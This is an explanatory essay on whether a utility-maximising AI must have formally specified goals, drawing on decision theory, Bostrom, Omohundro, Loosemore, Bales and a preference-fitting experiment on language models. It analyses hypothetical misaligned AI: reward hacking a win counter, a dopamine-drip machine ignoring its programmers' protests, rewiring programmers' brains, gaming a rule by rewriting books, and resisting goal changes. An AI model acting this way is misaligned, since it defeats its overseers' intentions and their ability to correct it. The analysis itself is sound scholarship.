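# Must a Utility-Maximising AI Have Its Goals Written in Formal Terms, and Where Do Such Goals Fail?

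## What a utility function is and what it means to specify one

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The idea comes from economics and from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will result. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted it to model a rational machine, which predicts the results of each available action, scores them, and takes the action with the highest average score. Dennis (2020) traces this model through game theory and economics back to the utilitarian philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*.

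The picture matters for AI safety because of an argument that Dennis examines. If an advanced machine always maximises its utility function, then making it friendly to humanity seems to require people to first work out how to express friendliness as a utility function. How hard that is, and whether it is necessary, depends partly on what "express" means.

### Outcomes, preferences and expected utility

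An outcome is one way things could turn out, described in enough detail to cover everything the agent cares about. A preference compares two outcomes. Decision theorists write A ⪯ B when the agent regards B as at least as good as A. The agent strictly prefers B if A ⪯ B but not B ⪯ A, and is indifferent, written A ~ B, if both hold.

A utility function u represents these preferences when u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ⪯ B. Its domain is the set of outcomes it assigns numbers to. If there are finitely many outcomes and the agent can rank them all in a single order, with ties allowed, such a function always exists, but its numbers carry no information beyond that order. For three outcomes, scores of 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking as scores of 1, 2 and 300.

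Order alone is too little once results are uncertain. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here the sum runs over all outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A. A utility maximiser is a system that chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If staying dry with free hands scores 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and getting wet 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility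 of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The gaps between the scores must therefore represent something beyond the order of the outcomes.

Gambles give the numbers in a utility function their meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam, as a holiday destination. We can offer this person a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery for Cardiff or Amsterdam, then adjust the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then the utility of Bangkok is 3/4.

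### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

This procedure assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern replaced the assumption with conditions on preferences alone. Write {pA, (1−p)B} for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. There are four conditions, or axioms:

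- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ⪯ B or B ⪯ A. The agent can compare every pair.
- Transitivity: if A ⪯ B and B ⪯ C, then A ⪯ C.
- Continuity: if A ⪯ B ⪯ C, then for some probability p, {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. Some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if A ⪯ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ⪯ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p. Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides does not reverse a preference.

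Continuity, the least obvious of the four, implies that no outcome is so terrible that an agent would refuse every gamble that includes it, however small the chance. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person who crosses the street to pick up a dropped $10 bill, accepting a tiny risk of death for a small gain.

For a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries that one can build from them, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that, for any two lotteries L and M,

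L ⪯ M ⇔ EU(L) ≤ EU(M)

where EU is the expected utility that u gives. In words, an agent with preferences of this kind chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some number attached to outcomes.

The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. If u represents the preferences, so does u′ = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. The holiday scores of 0, 3/4 and 1 could be replaced with 1, 4 and 5 by taking 4u + 1. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ in the same way. A utility of 10 therefore has no meaning by itself, and one agent's 10 is not comparable with another's.

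The theorem derives a utility function from preferences, whereas a designer who builds a machine to maximise a function starts by writing the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for either order, since one can take preferences as basic and derive utility from them, or take utility as basic and derive what to prefer. A function derived from preferences is an as-if utility, which describes a system's choices whether or not anything inside the system computes it.

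### A robot that fetches coffee

A standard example in discussions of AI safety is a machine with the task of bringing someone coffee. The forum post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* gives the machine this utility function:

U(o) = 1 if the user has coffee in outcome o, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the machine is a household robot with two routes from the kitchen. The hallway has a door that is sometimes locked, and by that route the robot succeeds with probability 0.80. The way through the living room succeeds with probability 0.95, but the robot's wheels are muddy and ruin the carpet. The expected utilities are:

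EU(hallway) = 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80

EU(living room) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

A utility maximiser goes through the living room, because that route has the higher expected utility and damage to the carpet does not lower it. The user may or may not have coffee and the carpet may or may not be clean, which gives four kinds of outcome. U assigns 1 to both outcomes with coffee and 0 to both without. Even if the robot predicts the damage perfectly, that prediction affects only the probabilities of the outcomes, not their utilities. Rescaling the utilities to 5 and 1 does not change the choice, since the living room then scores 4.8 and the other route 4.2.

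The carpet affects the choice only if someone includes it in the function. Suppose a ruined carpet subtracts an amount c. The living room then scores 0.95 − c, and the hallway scores higher once c is greater than 0.15. So a designer who wants a clean carpet must in effect value it more than a 15-percentage-point better chance of coffee.

### Goals, rewards and losses

Several other things in AI are called "goals" or "objectives", and they differ from a utility function in what they score and when.

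The oldest of them comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a desired state. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, describe the classical planning problem as a formula for the initial state, a set of operators that change the state, and a second formula, the goal, which describes the states the plan should end in. A plan either reaches one of those states or fails, and all plans that reach one are equally good. This definition was dominant at the time. In Haddawy and Hanks's survey of three planning conferences held between 1992 and 1996, 55 of the 67 papers with a working algorithm and a clear definition of success used it. Dennis contrasts this kind of goal with the paper-clip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that makes as many paper clips as it can, whereas a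 planner's goal would be closer to "enough paper clips".

Choosing the plan most likely to reach a goal can be the same as choosing the plan with the highest expected utility. Haddawy and Hanks conclude that the two rules always agree only if utility takes a constant high value wherever the plan reaches the goal and a constant low value everywhere else. The coffee robot's U has this form, so a planner with the goal formula "the user has coffee", looking for the plan most likely to succeed, would also pick the living room. The lecture slides *Decisions under Uncertainty* likewise give utility 1 to every world that satisfies a simple goal.

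Utility functions in general can express more than this. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, rocks are delivered to a depot, where three tons are better than two and anything under two is useless. A function with several values can express that ranking, which a single all-or-nothing formula cannot. They also list deadlines, partial success, and incidental costs, such as the carpet, among the things a plain goal formula leaves out.

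In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and a reward function scores each step. Training pushes the system towards behaviour that earns a high total reward over the long run. For the coffee robot, a designer might set a reward of 1 when the cup arrives and a penalty of 0.01 for every second before that. Adding up the rewards gives a number for each complete run, so a reward function does yield a utility function over runs. However, its purpose is to steer learning, and a trained robot can keep fetching coffee after its engineers have switched the reward signal off.

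A training loss, a number that a training procedure reduces by adjusting a model's parameters, is even further from a utility function. If the robot has a component that recognises cups, the loss might be that component's average error on a set of labelled photographs. This loss ranks possible settings of the component rather than states of the kitchen.

### Formal, explicit, symbolic, fixed in advance

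People who say that an AI needs a "formal goal" or an "explicit utility function" may mean any of four properties, and a function can have some of them without the others.

A utility function is formal if it is mathematically definite, meaning that it assigns exactly one number to each outcome in its domain. Even a neural network, which is a large numerical function whose parameters come from training, can fully meet this requirement by always giving the same score for the same description of an outcome.

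A utility function is explicit if the system stores it in an inspectable form. Haddawy and Hanks describe the extreme case of planning without one, in which a "black-box" preference model reports only whether one outcome is preferable to another. A planner that has only this model must construct two complete plans, work out every possible outcome of each, submit the outcomes for comparison, discard the worse plan and start again. A planner with a goal formula can match the formula against the effects of its operators and work backwards from the goal. An inspectable function is therefore useful to the planner as well as to the people who oversee it.

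A symbolic function is one that people have written in a formal language with every term defined. Winning at chess is easy to express this way because the rules already define every term. The coffee robot's U is only partly symbolic, because the 1 and the 0 are mathematical but the condition "the user has coffee" is in English. A fully symbolic version would need a predicate such as Has(user, coffee) and a definition of it, perhaps a cup holding at least 150 millilitres of brewed coffee within the user's reach, and then definitions of "brewed coffee" and "reach". A neural network that scores kitchens for the presence of coffee is formal, because it gives a number for every input, but it isn't symbolic, because its designers never wrote a definition of coffee.

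Working systems use both kinds of representation. Dennis describes Arkin and colleagues' "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which can veto a targeting decision based on symbolic representations of the laws of war. Dennis also describes an approach in which an agent learns two reward functions from data, one for its task and one for the ethical constraints on it.

A utility function has the fourth property, being fixed in advance, if people settle its content before the system acts and the content then stays the same. The forum post on coffee stresses this property in a footnote. Any agent that acts coherently enough has some utility function that describes its preferences, but it doesn't follow that anyone can build an agent whose function they knew and chose beforehand.

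The table below sorts some simple cases by these properties.

| Case | Formal | Explicit | Symbolic | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program's score of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A planner's goal formula, which users replace with each request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A neural network that scores outcomes and keeps learning from feedback | Yes | Stored, but hard to inspect | No | No |
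| The sentence "bring the user coffee" in a system's standing instructions | No | Yes | No | The wording is |
| The as-if utility of an agent with consistent preferences | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

The same forum post asks what it would concretely take to give a superintelligent machine a utility function that its builder chose in advance, even one as foolish as the coffee robot's. The answer depends on whether a utility-maximising system must have its function in symbolic form, whether it is enough for the function to be formal, or whether the system need only behave as if it had one. If the builders do write the function in symbols, does the robot stop when it meets something their definitions don't cover, or does it carry on and competently pursue something nobody wanted?

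## The argument that a maximiser needs its goal written in formal terms

The case for writing an AI's goal out in symbols has four premises:

1. An advanced AI will act by maximising a utility function.
2. So it must contain that function.
3. A computer can contain it only as definitions that end in machine primitives, the basic operations and memory locations that programs work with.
4. Someone must write those definitions before the system runs.

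People must therefore specify the goal of an advanced AI in explicit formal terms.

A "formal goal" can mean one that is formal, explicit, symbolic or fixed in advance, and the premises add these four properties in that order. One can accept the early premises without accepting the conclusion, as the two writers who supply most of the argument do.

### A self-improving agent that spells out its own goal

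Premises 1 and 2 draw most on the work of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. Such a system may consist of neural networks, theorem provers or anything else, because he expects the same pressures to act on all of them.

A powerful system can change its own software. An improvement benefits the system for the rest of its existence, but a mistake that alters its goals does damage for just as long, judged by the goals it has now. The builders may have left those goals implicit, "buried, encoded in an algorithm". If the system can foresee that later versions of itself will also make changes, it has a reason to work out what its goals are and record them clearly, so that those versions keep serving them. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk,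 concludes that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions.

Omohundro gives two reasons for an AI to have a utility function. The first is that goals conflict. A robot that plays both chess and checkers has to decide how to trade one off against the other, and it can do so by assigning each outcome a single number. The second is that an agent without consistent preferences wastes resources. Suppose it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, which breaks the transitivity axiom. It will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better by its own standards. Rivals can also make money from such an agent by offering it bets that it will accept and is certain to lose. Markets and natural selection gradually remove the inconsistencies that competitors currently exploit. A self-improving AI could also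 look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and fix those that take few enough resources to repair.

The agent at the end of this process calculates expected utility from a probability distribution, P, and a utility function, U, but what it learns about the world changes only P. Omohundro thinks it critical that the agent represent U explicitly and protect it, because any change to U changes all its later behaviour. Such a change could, for example, turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them.

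These considerations do not support premise 2 equally well. The point about driving in circles concerns behaviour, so it shows at most that the agent will act as if it were maximising something. The reason for an explicit function comes from self-modification, but a system could keep its goal intact without a formula. It could avoid modifying the part of itself that holds the goal, or compare each new version's choices with its own over many test cases.

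Omohundro's argument doesn't support premise 4, because on this account the system writes the formula itself after it has started running. The forum post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* discusses his argument alongside a related prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself haphazardly at first, with some drift in its values, and to freeze those values once it could improve itself reliably. It might then end up with a utility function that nobody had written or wanted.

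### Bostrom's programmer and the word "happiness"

The best-known statement of premise 3 is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagines someone programming a "seed AI", an early system that will go on to improve itself. The programmer wants it to promote happiness, and so needs a function that gives every possible world a utility in proportion to the happiness in it. But "happiness" is not a basic term in any programming language, and a philosopher's paraphrase, such as the enjoyment of our human potential, replaces one undefined phrase with several. Bostrom insists that the definition be written in the terms of the programming language, and ultimately in mathematical operators and the addresses of individual memory registers.

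Some functions are easy to write at that level. Omohundro describes a chess robot with a register that counts the games it has won. The goal "Make this register as big as possible" is defined in terms of a memory address, as Bostrom requires, but the robot can satisfy it by adding to the count without playing any chess. Omohundro proposes stating the function in terms of what should happen in the world, which Bostrom's programmer doesn't know how to do.

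Even mundane goals are hard to define. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks what would count as a paperclip for a machine whose goal is to make as many as possible. Do staples count, or C-clamps? Does a paperclip count if it is 20 nanometres long, so flimsy that it would snap in use, or only simulated on a computer? Giving the machine a sample and asking for more like it doesn't help much, because someone still has to say whether "like" means sharing the sample's shape, its history, or even the dust on its surface. The definition also matters to people's safety. Petersen points out that if an object counts as a paperclip only when it has a fair chance of being useful, a machine that converts all the paper and all the people into paperclips has defeated its own goal.

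Bostrom took the difficulty as a reason to give up on coding such goals by hand, which he called "hopelessly out of reach" in a passage that Petersen quotes. The same chapter of the book then turns to indirect methods. *Superintelligence 20*, a post written for an online reading group, lists five methods from the first part of the chapter. One is writing the values out explicitly. The others include reinforcement learning and giving the system temporary goals, to be replaced once it has concepts good enough for the real ones. In a talk excerpted in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, Bostrom called spelling out everything we care about in a language like C++ or Python "a task beyond hopeless", and proposed an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value.

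So Bostrom accepted premise 3 for anyone who writes a goal by hand, but rejected premise 4. Reading his passage on happiness as advice to programmers reverses its meaning.

### Five ways to give a machine the goal of fetching coffee

If happiness is out of reach, perhaps a humbler and even a foolish goal is not. The coffee robot's utility function comes from *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?*, which a forum user called mlogan wrote in 2018. Everyone agrees that a superintelligent machine with this function would be a disaster. The post considers five routes by which someone might install it:

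1. Define "having coffee" by the location and properties of atoms.
2. Let the machine try things, and tell it after each attempt whether you have coffee.
3. Teach it human language and then say "bring me coffee".
4. Teach it to work with formal systems, and enter the instruction in a formal language.
5. Point out that a person could decide to maximise the coffee function slavishly, which would prove that such an agent can exist.

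mlogan sets feedback aside because it involves no function chosen in advance, and objects to the spoken instruction because the machine would already have to be motivated to obey it. The remaining three bear directly on the argument.

In physical terms, we could say that the user has coffee when at least 150 millilitres of liquid with the composition of brewed coffee is within half a metre of the user's body. But coffee spilled in the user's lap would meet this definition, and so would a stranger's sealed flask of coffee on the next seat. We could add clauses about containers and ownership, but ownership isn't a property of atoms, and we would still have to specify which atoms make up the user. mlogan's worry is that nobody knows how to begin writing a definition that a competent person would take seriously, not that people will use one this crude. The post compares the task to recognising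 cats in photographs by formally defining "cat" in terms of pixels, which no researcher would attempt and which would make AI unnecessary if it could be done.

This is strong evidence that people can't write the definition, but weaker evidence that none exists. If a person could sort every physical arrangement into "has coffee" and "doesn't", then some function from arrangements to 1 and 0 would match that sorting, however long the function was. The physics route also assumes that utility should be a function of physical arrangements. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* argues against this view, which it calls "reductive utility". On that view, each possible world is one physical configuration of the universe, and the utility function has to be computable from the configuration.

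A machine that is good at logic might accept an instruction in a formal language, such as "maximise the function that is 1 if Has(user, coffee) and 0 otherwise". It could then prove, for instance, that Has(user, coffee) follows from Delivered(cup), given a rule to that effect. The proof would be correct even if neither expression was connected to anything in the kitchen. mlogan considers a formal instruction worse than one in plain speech. Both assume a machine that is already motivated to carry out instructions, but the formal one also assumes a formal version of "I have coffee", which is what the exercise was meant to produce.

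mlogan allows one exception. If the goal is itself about a formal system, such as playing good chess or finding a proof of a mathematical conjecture, then stating it formally is easy. Someone who replied to the post added ordinary software to the list, having written code that very morning to insert a record in a database. But that code worked by dictating every step, and the same person thought this was the general pattern: the goals we can specify precisely enough to prove things about belong to systems with little power to do anything we didn't ask for. That holds for the database but not for a strong chess program, which finds moves its authors never thought of. The better dividing line is the one mlogan draws, between goals about formal systems and goals about the world.

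Suppose a person resolves to do nothing in life except get coffee. mlogan gives this person two options. They can try to formalise "having coffee", which returns them to the original problem, or they can rely on their ordinary sense of what that means, in which case they aren't pursuing a formal goal specified in advance.

This is a successful reply to someone who says that formal specification must be possible, but it also counts against the argument that formal specification is necessary. The coffee fanatic could plan, deceive, steal and adapt to a closed café without a definition. Perhaps no human is consistent enough to count as a true maximiser, but pursuing a goal single-mindedly and resourcefully does not seem to require a formula.

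mlogan drew a large conclusion from the failure of all these routes. Much alignment research at the time consisted of formal results about utility functions, for example proofs that simple attempts to give an AI an off switch fail. If nobody can give a machine a chosen function about the real world, mlogan argued, such results have no application there, and safety depends on which values training happens to instil. One person who replied agreed about the difficulty and drew a different lesson, that getting to the point where we can give an AI formal preferences about the world is most of the alignment problem.

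The conclusion is too broad in one respect. A theorem about every agent that maximises some utility function still applies to a trained system whose behaviour fits one, even if nobody knows what the function is. We lose only the results that require knowing the function, including any proof that a particular function is safe.

### Davis: why should ethics be harder to code than vision?

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) objects that the argument in the passage on happiness would also rule out abilities that Bostrom expects AI to have. Davis compares it to arguments from the 1960s that machines could never think because all they do is manipulate registers. Recognising a face must also end in operations on registers, and nobody can define a face in those terms either. Davis asks why Bostrom assumes that AI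 will master vision but fail at ethics.

Davis thought that giving a machine the understanding of ethics people have today was one of the easier problems in AI. A machine would need that understanding to follow a story, and even more to manipulate people, as Bostrom fears a superintelligence will, since a manipulator who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage. Davis could not see what would be technically difficult about getting a machine to comply with morality once it understood it.

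Davis also proposed choosing a group of admirable people, now dead, whose biographies the machine has read, and instructing it not to do anything that they would mostly have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead because a machine could change the preferences of the living. He meant this only as a minimum standard that would rule out extermination and slavery, and he admitted that it would be useless until machines understood people very well.

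The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. MIRI accepts that an AI could come to understand human morality but denies that this would make it moral, since a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. MIRI also distinguishes ethics from vision. It is fairly easy to check whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, and people could even leave the problem of vision to an AI that starts out blind. Progress in ethics is harder to check because people disagree about the answers, and a system that gets ethics wrong may still be just as powerful.

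The sharpest part of MIRI's reply is about when the programmers give the AI its rule. MIRI imagines an AI whose task is to do what Gandhi would want. If programmers write this rule before the AI understands people, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves, and so face the same problem as Bostrom's programmer. If they wait and ask the AI to interpret the rule, they need to have already built safeguards that assure them it will do so honestly. A member of the reading group behind *Superintelligence 20* found a cruder loophole in Davis's rule. The machine might rewrite any books the programmers use to identify the admirable dead.

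Davis has turned out to be right about understanding. Language models trained on ordinary text can discuss happiness or cruelty at length, though nobody defined either word for them in code. This undermines premise 3 as a claim about what a computer can represent. MIRI doesn't dispute this in its reply, but locates the difficulty in making the system act on a value rather than in representing it. Davis's review offers little on that problem beyond the remark that the difficulty is hard to see.

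### Loosemore: a goal walled off from what the system knows

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), the AI researcher Richard Loosemore attacks the design that the argument presupposes, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system stores its knowledge as propositions made of symbols that each have a fairly clear meaning. A separate module holds statements of the system's goals, along with an expected utility function that scores states of the world.

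The paper's title refers to a well-known story about a machine of this kind. People tell it to maximise human happiness, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The programmers protest that they didn't mean this, but the machine carries on. Loosemore argues that the story is incoherent. A highly intelligent system would know that its abstract symbols apply to the world only loosely, that it has to cut its searches short, and that long chains of reasoning go wrong. The programmers' protest is excellent evidence that this chain has gone wrong. To ignore it, the system would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

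His alternative is a large population of simple units that adjust to one another simultaneously, each responding to many weak constraints. Goals would work by the same mechanism as thought, so everything the system knows could influence what it tries to do, and no single formula could ruin the whole system. He compares the two designs' track records. Nobody had built a logical system of the first kind with general human-level ability, while about seven billion humans were examples of the second kind.

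Loosemore quotes a reply that Yudkowsky had already made to an earlier critic. Yudkowsky argued that whatever part of an AI rejects foolish instructions is also code that somebody wrote, not the ghost people imagine reading the code and deciding which instructions to follow. He thought it an extremely good idea to have code that checks the AI's goals against the programmers' intentions, but warned that this code can be wrong too. For example, a system told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might find that the most effective way is to rewire their brains. Loosemore answers that a system instructed to check before acting would have to ask the programmers before it rewired them.

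Omohundro's two-part agent shows where the charge of incoherence fails. When the programmers object to the drip, the system learns that the drip isn't what they meant. This is a fact about the world, so it changes P but not U. If U rewards dopamine, the drip still scores highest. The robot in the kitchen was in the same position, since it could predict the damage to the carpet perfectly and still drive across it. A system can readily revise its beliefs and never revise its utility function, because a utility function isn't a belief and evidence can't show it to be false. Nate Soares of MIRI makes the underlying point in *The Value Learning Problem*, where he writes that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed", even where the formal specification fits human intentions poorly.

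Loosemore's paper is more persuasive as advice about design. Engineers don't have to keep the goal in a module that learning cannot change. If a system's goal uses the same concept of happiness as the rest of its knowledge, the system can treat a protest from the programmers as evidence about what the goal is. It must still give the protest the right weight, but the engineers don't need to write a separate definition of happiness by hand. Developments since 2014 also support his view of architecture. The most capable systems today are neural networks, which are closer to his second design than to his first, although engineers still train them against numerical objectives.

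### Which premises are in dispute

All four premises are open to dispute, though not to the same degree. Loosemore rejects premise 1 outright, and the reading group raised a milder doubt about it. Bostrom notes that people don't try to shut down the process by which they acquire new values, partly, he says, because humans are not well described as utility maximisers. The group's organiser asked why that description should fit an AI so much better. Premise 2 depends on whether a system can behave like a maximiser without storing its utility function anywhere. The theorems about consistent preferences bear directly on that question.

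Premise 3 has two readings. The weaker is that every program's operations end in machine primitives. This is true even of a neural network that detects cats in photographs, which only does arithmetic on numbers in memory. The argument depends on the stronger reading, that the program gets from "cat" to arithmetic through a definition that a person could write down. This is false for cats, as mlogan's own comparison shows, and since language models arrived it has looked false for happiness too.

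Two considerations still favour premise 4. The first is Bostrom's argument, as reported in *Superintelligence 20*, that a system that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent any human value, while one that is already superintelligent may resist having its goals changed. If there is no time between these two stages, people have to supply the goal themselves at the start. *Varieties of Doom*, a 2025 forum essay, names Bostrom and disagrees, holding that AIs will probably understand what we mean before they become superintelligent. There would then be a period when the system has the concepts and people can still change its goals.

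The other consideration is an old problem about reasons, which Petersen calls Hume's dilemma after the philosopher David Hume. To learn something, a system needs a standard by which it can be right or wrong. If it revises its ultimate goal because the goal failed to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was its ultimate goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it hasn't learned anything. Either way, the real goal apparently has to be there from the start. Petersen answers that overall coherence among a system's goals and beliefs can serve as the standard without being a goal itself. But even if the dilemma holds, people need to write only a standard for learning beforehand, such as a training objective or a rule for weighing human judgements, and that can be far shorter than a definition of happiness or even of coffee.

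## Acting as if maximising a function, and containing one

Premise 2 of the argument for formal goals holds that an AI which maximises a utility function must contain that function. The mathematics behind premise 1 does not support this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern representation theorem shows that if an agent's choices are consistent, a utility function can describe them. The proof never refers to the agent's internal workings, so it shows only that the agent acts as if it were maximising that function.

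Two versions of the coffee robot show the difference between acting as if maximising a utility function and containing one. The first stores a utility function and a probability for each route, and goes through the living room because that route has the higher expected utility. The second stores only the rule "go through the living room unless something blocks it". As long as these are the only routes, both robots make the same choices and can be described as maximising the same utility function. An engineer who wants to protect the carpet can make the first robot switch to the hallway by subtracting a large enough penalty from the utility of any outcome with a ruined carpet. The second robot has no stored utility to change. If the owner opens a third, more reliable route, only the first robot will use it.

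In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales separates the claim that advanced AI will calculate expected utilities from the claim that it will act as if it did. He considers only the second, weaker claim, because a forecast of what a system will do doesn't depend on which of the two is true. The difference matters more to people who want to write, inspect or correct an AI's goal, because they need the goal to be somewhere they can access it.

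### Any behaviour maximises something

Even the weaker claim may be empty. Bales describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. It ends up with an apple again and three pence less. This seems to violate transitivity, but a utility function can represent the agent's preferences if they depend on the time. The agent might value a banana above an apple at time 1, a carrot above a banana at time 2, and an apple above a carrot at time 3. These preferences concern different outcomes, so they don't form a cycle.

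Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whom Bales cites, gave a version of this in 2018 that covers every possible agent. Take any policy π, meaning a rule that fixes what the agent does after each possible sequence of events. Let an outcome be a whole history h, which lists everything the agent observes and does from start to finish. Then define:

U_π(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

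An agent that follows π produces a history with a utility of 1 whatever the world does, so its expected utility is 1. No other policy can do better, because 1 is the highest possible utility, so following π maximises expected utility. The same argument applies to a robot that fetches coffee, a robot that spins on the spot until its battery dies, and a rock, whose policy is to do nothing.

So premise 1 is true of everything if we allow any utility function, and we can't infer anything about what an AI will do from knowing that it will satisfy the premise. Premise 2 then becomes very hard to believe. The spinning robot, for example, doesn't contain U_π, and may be spinning only because a wheel is jammed.

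Defenders of the utility picture can reply that they mean a fairly simple function over outcomes in the ordinary sense, such as whether the user ends up with coffee. We can use such a function to predict behaviour. If we know that the robot maximises the chance of coffee, we can predict that it will go through the living room when someone locks the hallway door. We can't use U_π this way, because to work out its value in a new situation we must already know what the robot does there.

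This is a good account of which utility functions are useful, but neither the theorem nor simplicity alone gives us the restriction. "Always turn left" is a very simple policy, and the function that rewards it is just as simple. So we need a separate reason to expect an AI to care about how things turn out.

Training may give us a reason to expect advanced AI to pursue outcomes. Developers often grade a system on results, such as whether its code passes a set of tests. A system that preferred going in circles would score badly, so training would tend to remove that preference. This argument is plausible and consistent with Shah's construction. But it depends on how developers train AI, so it can fail where training rewards something other than results.

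Bales similarly holds that a utility model becomes informative once we limit which utility functions and probabilities the system could have, since both are otherwise free to vary, and that setting those limits requires real knowledge of the system. Bales then asks whether that knowledge might be more useful than the formal model. If we already know that a system wants coffee and plans well, the formula may not add much.

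### Would rivals force an AI to be consistent?

Omohundro's point about agents that lose money to their rivals is part of a longer argument, which Bales sets out in full. An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss. Systems as capable as people won't accept such trades, because developers, competition between products and AI-assisted research all push towards competence. They will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they were maximising expected utility.

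The argument has a gap even in its defence of the axioms. Philosophers have devised ruinous trades for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but nobody has devised any for agents that violate continuity. (Elliott Thornley disputes the case for completeness, which matters to designs that rely on incomplete preferences.) An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than take any gamble between A and C, however unlikely C is. Bales shows that, given a modest extra assumption, such an agent will pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, and the same amount to avoid a 0.01% chance. That may be unwise, but each payment lowers the agent's risk of C, so it isn't a guaranteed loss. An AI that regarded some catastrophe as infinitely bad might behave this way without being incompetent.

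Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every exploitable pattern. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board's preferences are circular even though each member's are consistent. Boards survive this because a rival can exploit the cycle only if the rival knows about it, wants to use it and controls the things the board is choosing between. A rival who can't exploit the cycle can still lie, make threats or know more about the market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against that.

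Consistency also has drawbacks. If a system describes the world in fine detail, maximising expected utility exactly takes more computation than any machine could carry out. Developers could also put the effort of making a system consistent into something more useful, such as improving its grasp of finance.

Omohundro's self-improving agent faces a further problem. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and builds a successor without the cycle, which prefers A to C. The successor will pay to trade C away for A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse. So an agent with inconsistent preferences doesn't clearly gain, by its current preferences, from building a consistent replacement.

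Bales still expects the need to avoid exploitation to push AI towards approximate utility maximisation, especially in situations that are common and where someone is likely to take advantage. Experiments are needed to determine how close a given system comes.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, among them receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each model saw each selected pair 20 times, 10 in each order, and its answers gave a probability of picking one outcome over the other.

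Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The team put 8,965 of them to each model, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or that had come up less often. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². This allows for a system that doesn't answer the same way every time. The probability of choosing x over y is:

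P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the two means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the system picks x about 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances, 1,000 numbers in all, until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

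Some set of utilities will always fit a model's choices best, so the test is whether the fitted utilities predict choices that the fitting didn't use. They predicted 50.3% of these correctly for a program that answered at random, and 92.0% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that the team used as a measure of scale. Preference cycles became rarer with scale, and in the largest models they occurred in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

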